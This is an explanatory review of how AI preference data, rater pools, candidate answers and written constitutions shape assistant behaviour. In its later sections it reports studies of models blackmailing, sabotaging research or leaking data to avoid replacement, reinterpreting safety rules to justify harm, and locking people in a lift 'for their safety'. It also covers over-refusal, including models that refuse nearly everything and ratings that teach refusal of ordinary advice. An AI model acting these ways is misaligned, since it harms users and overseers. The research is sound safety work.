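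These findings are consistent with the experiments in which a group's ratings changed the model. Black and white raters differ sharply on average in the lynching conversation, but somebody who guessed "unsafe" for every Black rater and "not unsafe" for every white one would still misjudge a third of the raters. Training combines thousands of ratings. If there are enough raters, individual quirks partly cancel out, but a tendency that a group shares does not. Background can therefore matter across a pool of raters even when it poorly predicts how each person will rate.

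What people ask for also varies modestly with their background. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale studied the instructions that PRISM participants wrote for an imagined assistant. They found that people with a graduate degree were about 11 percentage points more likely to request truthfulness, and Latin Americans 13 points less likely. Men were about 6 points less likely than women to request politeness. The researchers explored the data without prior hypotheses, so some of these links may be due to chance.

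### Raters who contradict themselves

Some of the variation within groups comes from individuals rating inconsistently. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases in which one person had rated two very similar items. In PRISM, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of these cases. In PluriHarms, for which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts, the figure was 36%. One rater scored a request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version of the same request at 0.

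An analysis of 44 cases in which a PRISM participant gave clearly different scores to an identical exchange attributed 25 of them to the participant having no real opinion, as with greetings. In another 14, the participant seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot. One participant scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 points one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

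In PluriHarms, removing inconsistent raters reversed nearly a fifth of the majority verdicts. The more consistent half of the raters judged prompts 13 points more harmful on average, so a developer who kept only consistent raters would probably get an assistant that refuses more. The scale may explain part of this connection, since anyone who rates nearly everything between 90 and 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters improves the reward model.

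Demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer can't use them to screen out inconsistent raters when recruiting. The developer can instead show each rater a few items twice, some of them reworded. If many raters contradict themselves on the same item, the question probably needs rewriting. If only one or two do, the developer can compare results with and without those raters before deciding whether to drop them.

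### Spending a rating budget

A developer with a budget for 30,000 ratings could spend it on more raters, more varied raters, or more ratings of each answer, but extra ratings are wasted if raters misunderstand the task. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that DICES raters tended to judge the whole conversation, although they were instructed to judge only the chatbot's last answer.

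This may have made the ratings stricter. Movva and colleagues found 27 conversations that GPT-4 considered safe and most raters considered unsafe. In 17 of them, the user had asked for advice, such as on medicine, law or relationships, and the chatbot had given a harmless reply. An assistant trained on such ratings could learn to refuse ordinary requests for advice, even if the raters were diverse. A trial with a few dozen people who explain their ratings would be a cheap way to catch this before buying the full set of ratings.

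Once the task is clear, the number of raters matters because each person brings their own habits to it. If ten people supply 3,000 ratings each, one person's habits shape a tenth of the data, compared with a three-hundredth if 300 people supply 100 each. Chance variation in the pool's average taste shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so this change would reduce it by a factor of about 5.5 at the same cost per rating. It would also require more recruiting and training, and each rater would have less practice. But relying on as few people as Anthropic did for its early assistant is risky for anything that depends on taste.

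The value of extra ratings per answer falls quickly. In DICES, the typical rater's judgments had a correlation of 0.51 with the average of the whole pool, and the average of three raters had a correlation of 0.72. A standard formula from test theory, the Spearman-Brown formula, gives nearly the same result. If a single rater's correlation with the consensus is r, then for the average of n raters it is

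r(n) = √( n × r² / (1 + (n − 1) × r²) )

By this formula, five raters would reach 0.80, ten 0.88 and twenty 0.94. Ten or twenty ratings per answer make sense for a test set, where each verdict matters, or for a contested question where the developer needs to know how opinions differ. For training, the same money might be better spent on new answers. Ali and colleagues' models improved when they learned from all of an answer's raters instead of just the first, but the researchers didn't test whether spreading the same number of ratings over more answers would have worked better.

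A varied pool of raters is worth paying for when groups might judge the same answer differently or notice different problems. A pool that mirrors the population often includes too few people from small groups to show these differences. A group that makes up 5% of users would contribute five people to a pool of 100, and the result of a yes-or-no question put to five people has a margin of error of about 44 percentage points. With 25 people, the margin falls to about 20 points. The developer can therefore recruit more people from small groups than their share of users, as in DICES, and reduce their weight when calculating an overall result. Movva and colleagues also recommend recording experiences relevant to the task, such as past exposure to online harm, because these may explain more than race or gender does.

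When rating honesty under pressure, raters' knowledge matters more than their variety. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 PRISM conversations and found that 12 contained factual claims. Nine of those 12 conversations had at least one error. In two cases the participant had preferred the answer with the most mistakes. Another participant dismissed accurate answers about the safety of Covid vaccines as propaganda. Raters in a larger or more representative pool would make the same kinds of errors, so the developer should pay for a smaller group who know the subject, or give raters time and sources to check the claims.

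For refusals, experts can judge how dangerous information is, while people from many backgrounds can better recognise an insult or a harmless use of alarming words. *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* compares the DICES raters with online safety specialists and argues against treating the specialists' verdicts as the truth. A developer could have both groups rate a few hundred borderline requests, then have the cheaper group rate the main batch for the kinds of request on which the two groups agree.

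Questions of value are the most expensive to rate because many raters from each side must judge the same answers. If 30 people from each of four groups rate every answer, 30,000 ratings cover only 250 answers. That is too few to train an assistant on every topic, but enough to find out which kinds of answer divide people. The developer can also save each group's ratings separately instead of reducing them to one score.

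## Choosing the answers that raters compare

A model can't learn about a difference in values from raters' choices if all the answers they compare fall on the same side of it, even if the raters perfectly represent the population. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want an answer that draws on their religion, such as "May the love and support of your faith bring you strength", while others would prefer a secular one, such as "Remember that healing takes time". If the model offers four secular answers, a religious rater can only pick the kindest or clearest of them, so the data will show a preference for kindness or clarity but not the rater's preference for a religious answer.

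The Bradley-Terry formula shows why more raters don't help. Suppose that a rater's score for an answer is

r = q + w × s

where q is the answer's general quality, s is 1 for a religious answer and 0 for a secular one, and w is the value this rater puts on religious comfort. The rater's choice between answers A and B depends only on the difference:

r(A) − r(B) = q(A) − q(B) + w × (s(A) − s(B))

If both answers are secular, the last term is zero for any value of w. The raters' choices are then as consistent with being devout as with being an atheist, however many people the developer asks. Pollsters face a similar problem, because the options on a questionnaire affect a poll's results. For this reason, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, cautions against treating ratings as people's true preferences.

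### What people choose and what models write

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tested how often this happens. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 adults, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, to match each country's population by age, gender, education and region. Each participant saw 20 of the researchers' 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for productivity tips or a funny wedding toast.

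They concentrated on two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had found in the World Values Survey, a long-running international study:

- Traditional values emphasise religion, family ties, respect for authority and national pride. Secular-rational values give these less weight, and favour reason, individual choice and openness to social change.
- Survival values put economic and physical security first, and go with low trust and tolerance. Self-expression values emphasise personal autonomy, equality for minorities, the environment and having a say in decisions.

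For each prompt, participants chose among four answers written by Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. One was the model's ordinary answer. The model wrote the other three when instructed to reflect different perspectives, and the researchers selected and labelled them. Two of these leaned towards opposite ends of a dimension, and the third was balanced. About 70% of the sets of answers varied along one of the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions, and the rest concerned individualism or gender roles.

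A secular-rational or self-expression choice counted as 1, a balanced choice as 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice as 0. Each person's score on a dimension was the average of their choices. In every country, scores on both dimensions centred on 0.5, with a substantial share of people on each side. The similarity between the five countries is surprising, since the same dimensions explain large differences between countries in the World Values Survey. Zhang and colleagues suspect that countries differ less on everyday prompts than on that survey's questions about God or abortion.

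The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts, 20 times each. GPT-4o compared every answer with the balanced one that participants had seen, which put models and people on the same scale. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. They leaned less strongly that way in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

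The models' English answers matched 41% of human preference scores. To get this figure, the researchers took the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. For example, if the minimums were 0.6 and 0.7, a person with scores of 0.65 and 0.9 would count as matched, but a person with 0.65 and 0.5 would not.

The other 59% do not necessarily dislike what models usually write, because the calculation leaves out every case in which a participant chose Llama's ordinary answer. Americans chose it 61% of the time and Indians 35%. Most of those answers leaned towards self-expression, so including them moves people closer to the models. Leaving them out also means that a typical American's score on each dimension is based on only about three choices, so some of the spread between individuals must be chance. Even with the ordinary answers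 included, many people in every country scored on the survival side, and people divided fairly evenly between traditional and secular-rational values.

### How alike model answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found more general uniformity. They had 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each, and compared the answers using embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together for texts with similar meanings. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarities between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote an identical sentence when asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth.

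Some of this resemblance comes from answering the same request. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured the similarity between pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs also had a similarity above 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared request doesn't explain all of the similarity, but neither team measured how similar people's answers would be. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river, but others compared it to a pickpocket, a glacier or a calligrapher. The models could evidently produce other ideas, and changing the prompt reliably made their answers more varied.

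Raters may have helped to make models' answers uniform. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that raters favour answers that a pretrained model considers highly probable, even over equally correct alternatives. A reward model that learned their preferences perfectly would reproduce this bias, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. But the paper also found that fine-tuning on example answers can leave a model's answers either too varied or too uniform, so a developer has to measure how varied they are.

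For preference data, variety of values is better measured by coverage, the share of candidate sets that include at least one answer expressing a given value. Embeddings are a poor measure because two condolences can differ greatly in wording and length while both leave out religion.

### Writing the answers together

Developers usually produce candidate answers by temperature sampling. The model answers the same prompt several times, choosing each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Zhang and colleagues found that with four answers per set, coverage averaged 15% for traditional values and 30% for survival values. Choosing tokens more randomly did not consistently broaden the range of values expressed.

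Asking for more answers is an inefficient remedy. If each answer independently has a probability p of expressing a value, then for n answers

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If four answers give 15% coverage, p is about 4%. Reaching 60% coverage would then take at least 23 answers, far more than a rater can sensibly compare, and even more if p is close to zero for some prompts.

Zhang and colleagues instead recommend negatively correlated sampling, in which the presence of one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. Their version needs only a prompt:

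1. The developer gives one model the user's request with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values", and asks it to mark where each response begins.
2. The model writes all four in a single reply. Every token depends on the text before it, so the model can make each new answer different from the ones it has already written.
3. A program splits the reply into four separate answers.
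4. The rater compares them like any other candidates.

Generating the answers together raised average coverage from 15% to 60% for traditional values and from 30% to 53% for survival values, although the instruction mentioned neither. For example, when GPT-4o answered "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" four times under ordinary sampling, it began every answer with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When it wrote the four answers together, it welcomed the break in one, offered to talk through the task in another, suggested working for just five minutes in a third, and in the last defended slowing down as worthwhile in itself.

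The improvement probably occurs because models can describe a range of answers much better than they can produce that range across separate attempts. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when models should have picked evenly among several options, they gave the same option in more than 94% of separate calls. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of how developers build training data, describes two other methods. One uses the same ability by having a model list several plausible answers with their probabilities. The other works on finished answers, keeping good but rare ones when selecting pairs for training.

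None of this requires interaction data, but negatively correlated sampling doesn't guarantee a complete set. 40% of the sets it produced still had no traditional answer, and 47% had no survival answer. The method can also produce stilted viewpoints, as when Llama opened an answer about procrastination with "As someone who values productivity". Zhang and colleagues told the model to leave out such introductions for the dataset they later released.

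### Training on different candidates

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the candidate answers affect what a model learns by keeping the prompts the same and changing where the answers came from. The prompts were opening messages from PRISM, 5,463 for training and 608 for testing. One version of the data had four answers per prompt sampled separately from Llama 3.3 70B, another had PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and the third had four answers per prompt that Llama 3.3 70B wrote together.

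For each of the four values, GPT-4o then played a rater with a fixed preference, such as always choosing the most traditional answer. The researchers tried four ways of teaching each preference to Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Prompt-steering puts ten example choices in the model's instructions and involves no training. Supervised fine-tuning uses only the chosen answers, while DPO also uses the rejected ones. In GRPO, the model writes new answers and GPT-4o rewards those that express the value more strongly than an answer from the dataset.

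GPT-4o also judged the results by comparing each adapted model's answers with the original model's. A win rate of 50% means no change in the intended direction. The table averages the win rates over the four values and both model sizes.

| Method | One model, sampled separately | 21 models, sampled separately | One model, written together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-steering | 50% | 52% | 60% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 51% | 55% | 69% |
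| DPO | 55% | 58% | 81% |
| GRPO | 53% | 56% | 75% |

Answers that one model wrote together beat answers sampled separately from 21 models in 31 of the 32 combinations of method, value and model size. The exception was prompt-steering the smaller model towards survival values. Gains were smallest for secular-rational values, where fine-tuning reached only 55% to 57%, probably because the original models already leaned that way. The GRPO comparison is slightly uneven. Some models trained on separately sampled answers degenerated into refusing or replying "no" to almost everything, so the researchers often kept models trained on such answers closer to their starting point than those trained on answers written together. The DPO comparison used nearly identical settings throughout and showed the largest advantage for answers written together.

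Using GPT-4o as both rater and examiner makes this a fair test of the candidates, since any mistakes in how it interprets "traditional" apply to all three datasets. On 120 comparisons that the researchers hand-labelled, GPT-4o was 86% accurate for traditional versus secular-rational values and 78% for survival versus self-expression. But no human checked whether the adapted models suited people who hold those values, and real raters are less single-minded. The experiment also covers only two broad dimensions. Zhang and colleagues consider the experiment strong evidence that ordinary sampling fails, and weaker evidence that their method would reveal other differences.

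The candidate answers also limit what raters can teach about refusals and honesty. If every answer to a question about killing a Python process is a refusal, raters can reward only the politest one. When a user insists that antibiotics cure colds, the set should include one answer correcting the claim and one accepting it, so that raters can reject the second. Asking for "diverse values" here could produce confident falsehoods that raters without the relevant knowledge might prefer. The developer should instead specify the contrast and have someone who knows the facts check the answers.

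### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used their method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. PRISM has 27,172 comparisons, counted the same way. Two thirds of the comparisons in Community Alignment are in languages other than English, and raters explained their choice in 44% of them. In the first round of each conversation, raters saw three answers written together and Llama's ordinary answer. In later rounds, all four answers were written together.

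At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so a developer can see how people disagree about the same set of answers. The median rater completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM, which makes the data better suited to studying individual tastes. To catch careless raters, the researchers included tests in which only one of the four answers addressed the request, and removed more than 350 people who repeatedly failed quality checks.

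The pool still has gaps. Among the Indian raters, 69% were men, and many people over 55 needed help by video call to use the software. The researchers offer a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but they could not balance it by education. Everyone also had to know some English to follow the instructions, which excluded many people whom an assistant in Hindi or Portuguese would serve.

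In an outside test, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on the Indian and Brazilian parts of the data and compared its answers with national profiles from GLOBE, an older study of managers' values. The match improved moderately for India and not at all for Brazil. Agarwal and colleagues argue that the dataset records preferences among generic answers more than the values behind them. But national averages may be the wrong target, because the dataset's creators found that people differed within countries and hardly at all between them.

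Agarwal and colleagues also found that training on varied data does not ensure varied models. They built a dataset from a representative values survey, using pairs of answers that took opposing stances, and trained a separate model for each of five countries with DPO. These models kept only about 18% of the variation between the countries' GLOBE profiles, compared with 30% for supervised fine-tuning.

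### Choosing the prompts

The prompt determines whether a difference in values can come up. For the 60 survey prompts, Zhang and colleagues chose the value dimension partly by which one gave the most distinct answers. The survey therefore shows that people disagree when the answers differ, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary requests call for such different answers. Participants also judged requests they had not made. Someone who isn't grieving may choose a condolence for its style, while a bereaved person might care mainly about whether it mentions God.

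In Community Alignment, raters began with prompts from a prepared list and then wrote their own. Llama drafted the list of 1,146 prompts under instructions to avoid politics, physical health, and mental or emotional health, among other subjects. The message about a loss would be very unlikely to appear on such a list. It could enter the data only through the raters' own prompts, where the researchers invited them to raise something important to them, such as religion, family or work.

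Requests from real users show what people ask when nobody has given them a task. Jiang and colleagues took 37,426 short English requests from WildChat, and GPT-4o classified 26,070 of them as open to several good answers. Creative writing made up 58% of these and brainstorming 15%, with some requests counted in more than one category. GPT-4o also proposed 314 categories that the researchers had not listed in advance. A developer can use such data to decide which subjects should have varied candidate answers. But the sample excludes other languages, long requests, toxic content and everything after the opening message, so it provides little evidence about users who push back.

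Reward models also predict people's preferences less accurately on open-ended requests. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) compared a reward model's predictions with people's estimates of how ten others would choose between two answers. In a small test of 150 pairs, the correlation was 0.80 for prompts with one correct answer and 0.57 for prompts with several. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 ratings per item and likewise found that reward models matched average human ratings less closely where people disagreed.

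A developer can look for missing answers before paying for thousands of comparisons. In a preliminary study with about 200 people per country, Zhang and colleagues let participants describe the answer they wanted if none of those offered suited them, and asked them to write their own answers to four other prompts. The researchers used these replies to decide which values the main survey should cover. A developer could use the same exercise to learn that grieving users want a mention of faith, or to find a contrast that the developer had not considered and the model had not produced.

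## Writing principles down instead of collecting ratings

A developer can write down how the assistant should behave and have a model apply the text, instead of paying raters to compare thousands of answers. Developers call such a document a constitution or a model specification. A written principle, such as "don't help anyone hurt other people", applies to every request, including those from people the developer has never met, while a rating applies only to one set of answers to one request. Outsiders can also read and dispute the document, which nobody can usefully do with 30,000 comparisons. But somebody has to choose the principles, and a model has to work out what they mean for a particular user.

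### How a principle becomes training data

At Anthropic, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, set out to train an assistant that would decline harmful requests without any human labels saying which answers were harmful. They started with a model that RLHF had trained only to be helpful, so it would help with almost anything. In the first stage, this model corrected its own answers:

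1. The model answers a request that someone designed to provoke a harmful answer. Asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, it recommends an app.
2. A program adds an instruction to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in the answer. The model replies that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy.
3. The program asks for a new version without the harmful content. The model now advises against the idea and mentions possible legal trouble.
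4. The program repeats the criticism and rewriting until there are four revisions, each time drawing one of 16 principles at random.
5. The developer fine-tunes a pretrained model on the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers so that it stays useful.

In the second stage, a model did the rater's job. The fine-tuned assistant wrote two answers to each harmful request. A feedback model then received the request, both answers and one principle, such as choosing the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers recorded the probability it assigned to each choice. If it gave A 70%, the reward model learned to predict 70% for A. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this means A's score should be about 0.85 higher than B's, since sigmoid(0.85) is 0.70. Treating A as the certain choice would keep pushing the scores further apart, and Bai and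 colleagues got much worse results that way. The rest of the training followed RLHF.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant more harmless than one trained on human labels of harm. The new assistant also almost never gave evasive replies such as "I can't answer that", which had been common in Anthropic's earlier assistant. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the workers who tested the assistants had instructions to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one, but those who supplied the older labels did not. Some of the improvement may come from asking for a different behaviour, not from replacing people with a model.

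### What people still supplied

Only the harm labels came entirely from a model. To teach helpfulness, Bai and colleagues used 135,296 human comparisons. People also wrote 42,496 of the 182,831 requests meant to provoke harmful answers, and a model generated the rest from human examples. The researchers wrote the principles and worked examples of how to apply them, and crowdworkers made about 18,400 comparisons to test the results. So a small pool of people still largely determined what the assistant learned to treat as a useful answer or a dangerous request. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that they chose the principles ad hoc, and recommended that a wider group revise them and adapt them to the places where people would use the assistant.

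Constitutions have since grown from lists of short instructions into long documents. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduced a version that explains the reasons for the behaviour it prescribes. The current text, *Claude's Constitution*, is the final authority on how Anthropic wants its assistant to behave. People inside and outside the company contributed to it, as did several Claude models. OpenAI's Model Spec combines background values with explicit rules, and OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* describes how the company revises the document as it learns from real use.

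A developer can turn a document like this into preference data automatically. In *Specalign* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), one model writes requests intended to make another break a rule from OpenAI's Model Spec. When a request succeeds, the model in training is shown the rules and writes a compliant answer, and the two answers form a pair. The researchers drew up ten small sets of rules and generated 277 to 720 pairs for each. Training raised average compliance scores from 0.73 to 0.80 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.89 to 0.93 for Qwen3 8B, and from 0.83 to 0.92 for GPT-oss 20B. A developer could use this method to adapt an assistant to new rules before anyone has used it. But models also generated the test cases and judged compliance, so the scores don't show whether users would read the rules the same way.

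### Teaching principles before behaviour

Examples of good behaviour often fit more than one principle. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with conversations in which an assistant expresses cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. The assistant might prefer affordable things, or American things, or it might just like cream cheese. Fine-tuning on these conversations doesn't give the model the information it needs to distinguish between these explanations.

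The researchers therefore added a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, called midtraining. They wrote two specifications, one explaining the cheese preferences by affordability and the other by attachment to America. For each, a model generated varied documents discussing the specification, and a copy of Llama 3.1 8B trained on them as ordinary text. Both copies were then fine-tuned on the same cheese conversations. Because they had learned different reasons for the same preferences, they came away with different values. The copy that had read about affordability preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

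Li and colleagues then tested the method on a safety problem in which a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and has a chance to prevent this, for example by leaking company data. The specification explained why fear of being replaced could distort the model's judgment. Midtraining followed by fine-tuning on simple conversations cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Fine-tuning on answers that included step-by-step reasoning, without midtraining, left the rates at 48% and 14%. This advantage may shrink with many more fine-tuning examples, which made the two methods perform about equally well in one of the models.

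They also compared three specifications built on the same five rules. One contained only the rules, one added explanations of the values behind them, and one added detailed subrules of about the same length as the explanations. Both additions reduced harmful actions. Explanations worked better than subrules against one failure, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify doing harm. In one Qwen model, the rate of this failure was 20% with the rules alone, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations.

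### Teaching Claude why

Anthropic reported similar results from its own assistant. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop models in fictional dilemmas from blackmailing people, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. This reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%.

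They then generated new answers to such dilemmas, using instructions that encouraged the assistant to think about honesty, rules and human authority. They removed the instructions before training, so the model saw only the answers, which more often explained the ethical reasons for the decision. Training on the best set of these answers reduced misconduct to about 3%.

The most efficient data looked quite different from the test. In this data, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the assistant gives a careful answer in line with the constitution. The assistant doesn't have to act, and its own future isn't at stake.

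| Fine-tuning data | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with better reasoning (about 30 million tokens) | about 3% |
| The same kind of data, in a larger amount (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting step | 19% |

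In the final rewriting step, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote its answer to fit. Leaving out this step removed nearly all the benefit, so the subject of the conversations alone can't explain the improvement. Kutasov and colleagues attribute it to teaching ethical reasoning as well as correct answers, though they don't claim to fully understand the mechanism. The rewritten answers may also have been better in ways unrelated to the reasons they gave.

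In another experiment, documents about the constitution, combined with stories about well-behaved AI, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a smaller Claude model, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers also changed the data that models used to practise refusing harmful requests. They kept the user's messages the same but added more varied background instructions and descriptions of tools the model never needed. Models improved somewhat faster on the dilemmas with this data mixed in.

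All of these tests concern an agent's own conduct, not differences among users. Blackmail is wrong whoever the user is, so the right behaviour doesn't depend on knowing what different people want. The results are good evidence that a model can apply a principle in unfamiliar situations, but they don't show that it can apply a principle such as "be respectful" to people who have different ideas of respect.

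Evidence on how well the effects of midtraining last is also mixed. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues mixed documents about well-behaved AI into the training data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. Its rate of bad choices on multiple-choice questions about AI conduct fell from 45% to 9%, and it still behaved better than an ordinary model after both received the same fine-tuning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a test with smaller differences in the same direction. However, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) cites research in which the effects tended to disappear after reasoning training, and other research in which they were weaker when a model had to resist active pressure. A developer therefore can't assume that a specification about honesty will keep an assistant from giving in when a user insists that antibiotics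 cure colds.

A model may learn much of its desired character from fine-tuning on conversations. In Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash documents describing its desired traits, then fine-tuned it on synthetic conversations that demonstrated them. They found that the conversations instilled the traits robustly, including in unfamiliar settings.

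### Asking the public for principles

The methods described so far can teach an assistant whatever principles a developer writes, including bad or one-sided ones. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, tested whether the public could write the principles. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults, selected to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They could not balance the sample by race and excluded people who had never heard of generative AI.

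Participants voted on statements about how an AI should behave and could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275. The researchers then divided participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted, and scored each statement by

group-aware consensus = P(agree | group 1) × P(agree | group 2)

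Suppose all 650 people in one group agree with a statement, and only 40% of the 350 people in the other group do. Overall support is 79%, but the score is only 0.40. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cutoff at about 0.72, so the statement would be excluded.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) warns that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The formula gives some protection to a minority large enough to form one of the two groups, but almost none to a smaller one. If 50 people in the larger group objected to a statement and everyone else agreed, the statement would score 0.92 and pass easily. Those 50 might be the only participants who understood how the principle would affect them, for instance because they had a disability or belonged to a small religion.

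About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility, and more often described what an assistant should do than what it should avoid. Sana and colleagues judged their models by the 75 principles in the public's constitution.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same to isolate the effect of the text. The models performed equally well on language and mathematics. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, including disability. Raters found the two about equally helpful but judged the model trained on Anthropic's constitution slightly more harmless, equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons.

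On political questions, the public's model gave answers that matched Americans' opinions two to three percentage points less, for every group from very conservative to very liberal, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion. But when asked whether the moon landing was fake, a controversial question with a factual answer, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. People who help write an assistant's principles may want it to be impartial rather than to agree with them, so a developer can't judge such an exercise by how closely the assistant's answers match opinion polls.

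The researchers had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution. They also included each principle independently, which left the model to resolve any conflicts between them. Participants therefore influenced which principles the assistant should follow but not their order of priority.

### Asking people about answers instead

In its 2025 survey on the Model Spec, OpenAI asked people to judge answers rather than the Model Spec. The participants lived in 19 countries, with about a third in the United States, and all could read English. For each prompt, they ranked four answers, three of which OpenAI had generated to represent different opinions. They also explained their choices and wrote criteria for a good answer.

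To compare these rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model apply the document to the same answers. Participants agreed with this model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is weaker support for the Model Spec than it appears. As OpenAI acknowledges, the document leaves room for interpretation, and the ranking model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the text. Some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the document itself.

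OpenAI used the disagreements to draft changes to the document. Some came from a model's search for patterns, and others from a researcher who read the responses. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that people wanted the assistant to notice an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected some on grounds of principle or feasibility. Its review also considered risks that participants hadn't weighed, such as large-scale political manipulation. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. The study measured agreement with the Model Spec, not the behaviour of a model trained on the revised version.

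Both exercises looked for common ground. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, argue that reducing a divided society's views to a single text favours some people and presents their views as a consensus. They propose labelling each provision in one of three ways:

- Settled provisions have no serious objection after discussion.
- Contested provisions include a main version and one or more minority versions, which have equal standing in the document.
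- Underdetermined provisions leave the decision until the assistant's circumstances are known, for instance when different countries' laws conflict.

To count as contested, a disagreement must survive informed discussion, belong to a recognisable group of people, and concern values rather than facts. A disagreement over whether an assistant should take a side on abortion could qualify, unlike one over whether antibiotics cure colds. Beltoft and colleagues used simulations to test how well their process resists sabotage. The constitution stayed stable when half of the simulated citizens acted in bad faith, as long as three quarters of the deciding committee acted in good faith. They did not train an assistant on such a constitution.

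### Who interprets the principles

The main argument for a general principle is that it can protect people whom nobody consulted. A rule against confirming a dangerous dose of medicine applies in a country where the developer hired no raters, because the dose is dangerous there too. Some evidence also suggests that general principles can work. *C3AI* (2025) summarises an experiment by Kundu and colleagues in which a few principles about the good of humanity produced a relatively harmless assistant, while more specific ones gave finer control.

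But a model can apply a principle in ways the people who wrote it never intended. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) put GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary lift and gave it Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let humans come to harm. When a couple who seemed unaware of an epidemic lockdown asked to go to the lobby, the model locked them in for their own safety.

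The researchers then asked five models whether answers in real conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from Claude's constitution. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. Disagreement can be this common even when each model rarely dissents. If each of the five independently departed from the usual verdict 13% of the time, at least one would dissent in about half of all cases, since 1 − 0.87^5 is about 0.5.

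Some of the disagreement may also come from the wording. The original principles were for choosing the better of two answers, but He and colleagues rewrote them as requirements for a single answer. One of the most disputed rules required an answer to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", and it isn't obvious whether a recipe or a piece of code complies.

They found that the models generally preferred broad readings of the rules. But when broad and narrow readings of a rule against offending non-Western cultural traditions led to opposite verdicts, most of the models preferred the narrow one. A developer could include this rule to protect people missing from its rater pool, and the model could still overlook the kinds of offence the rule was meant to prevent.

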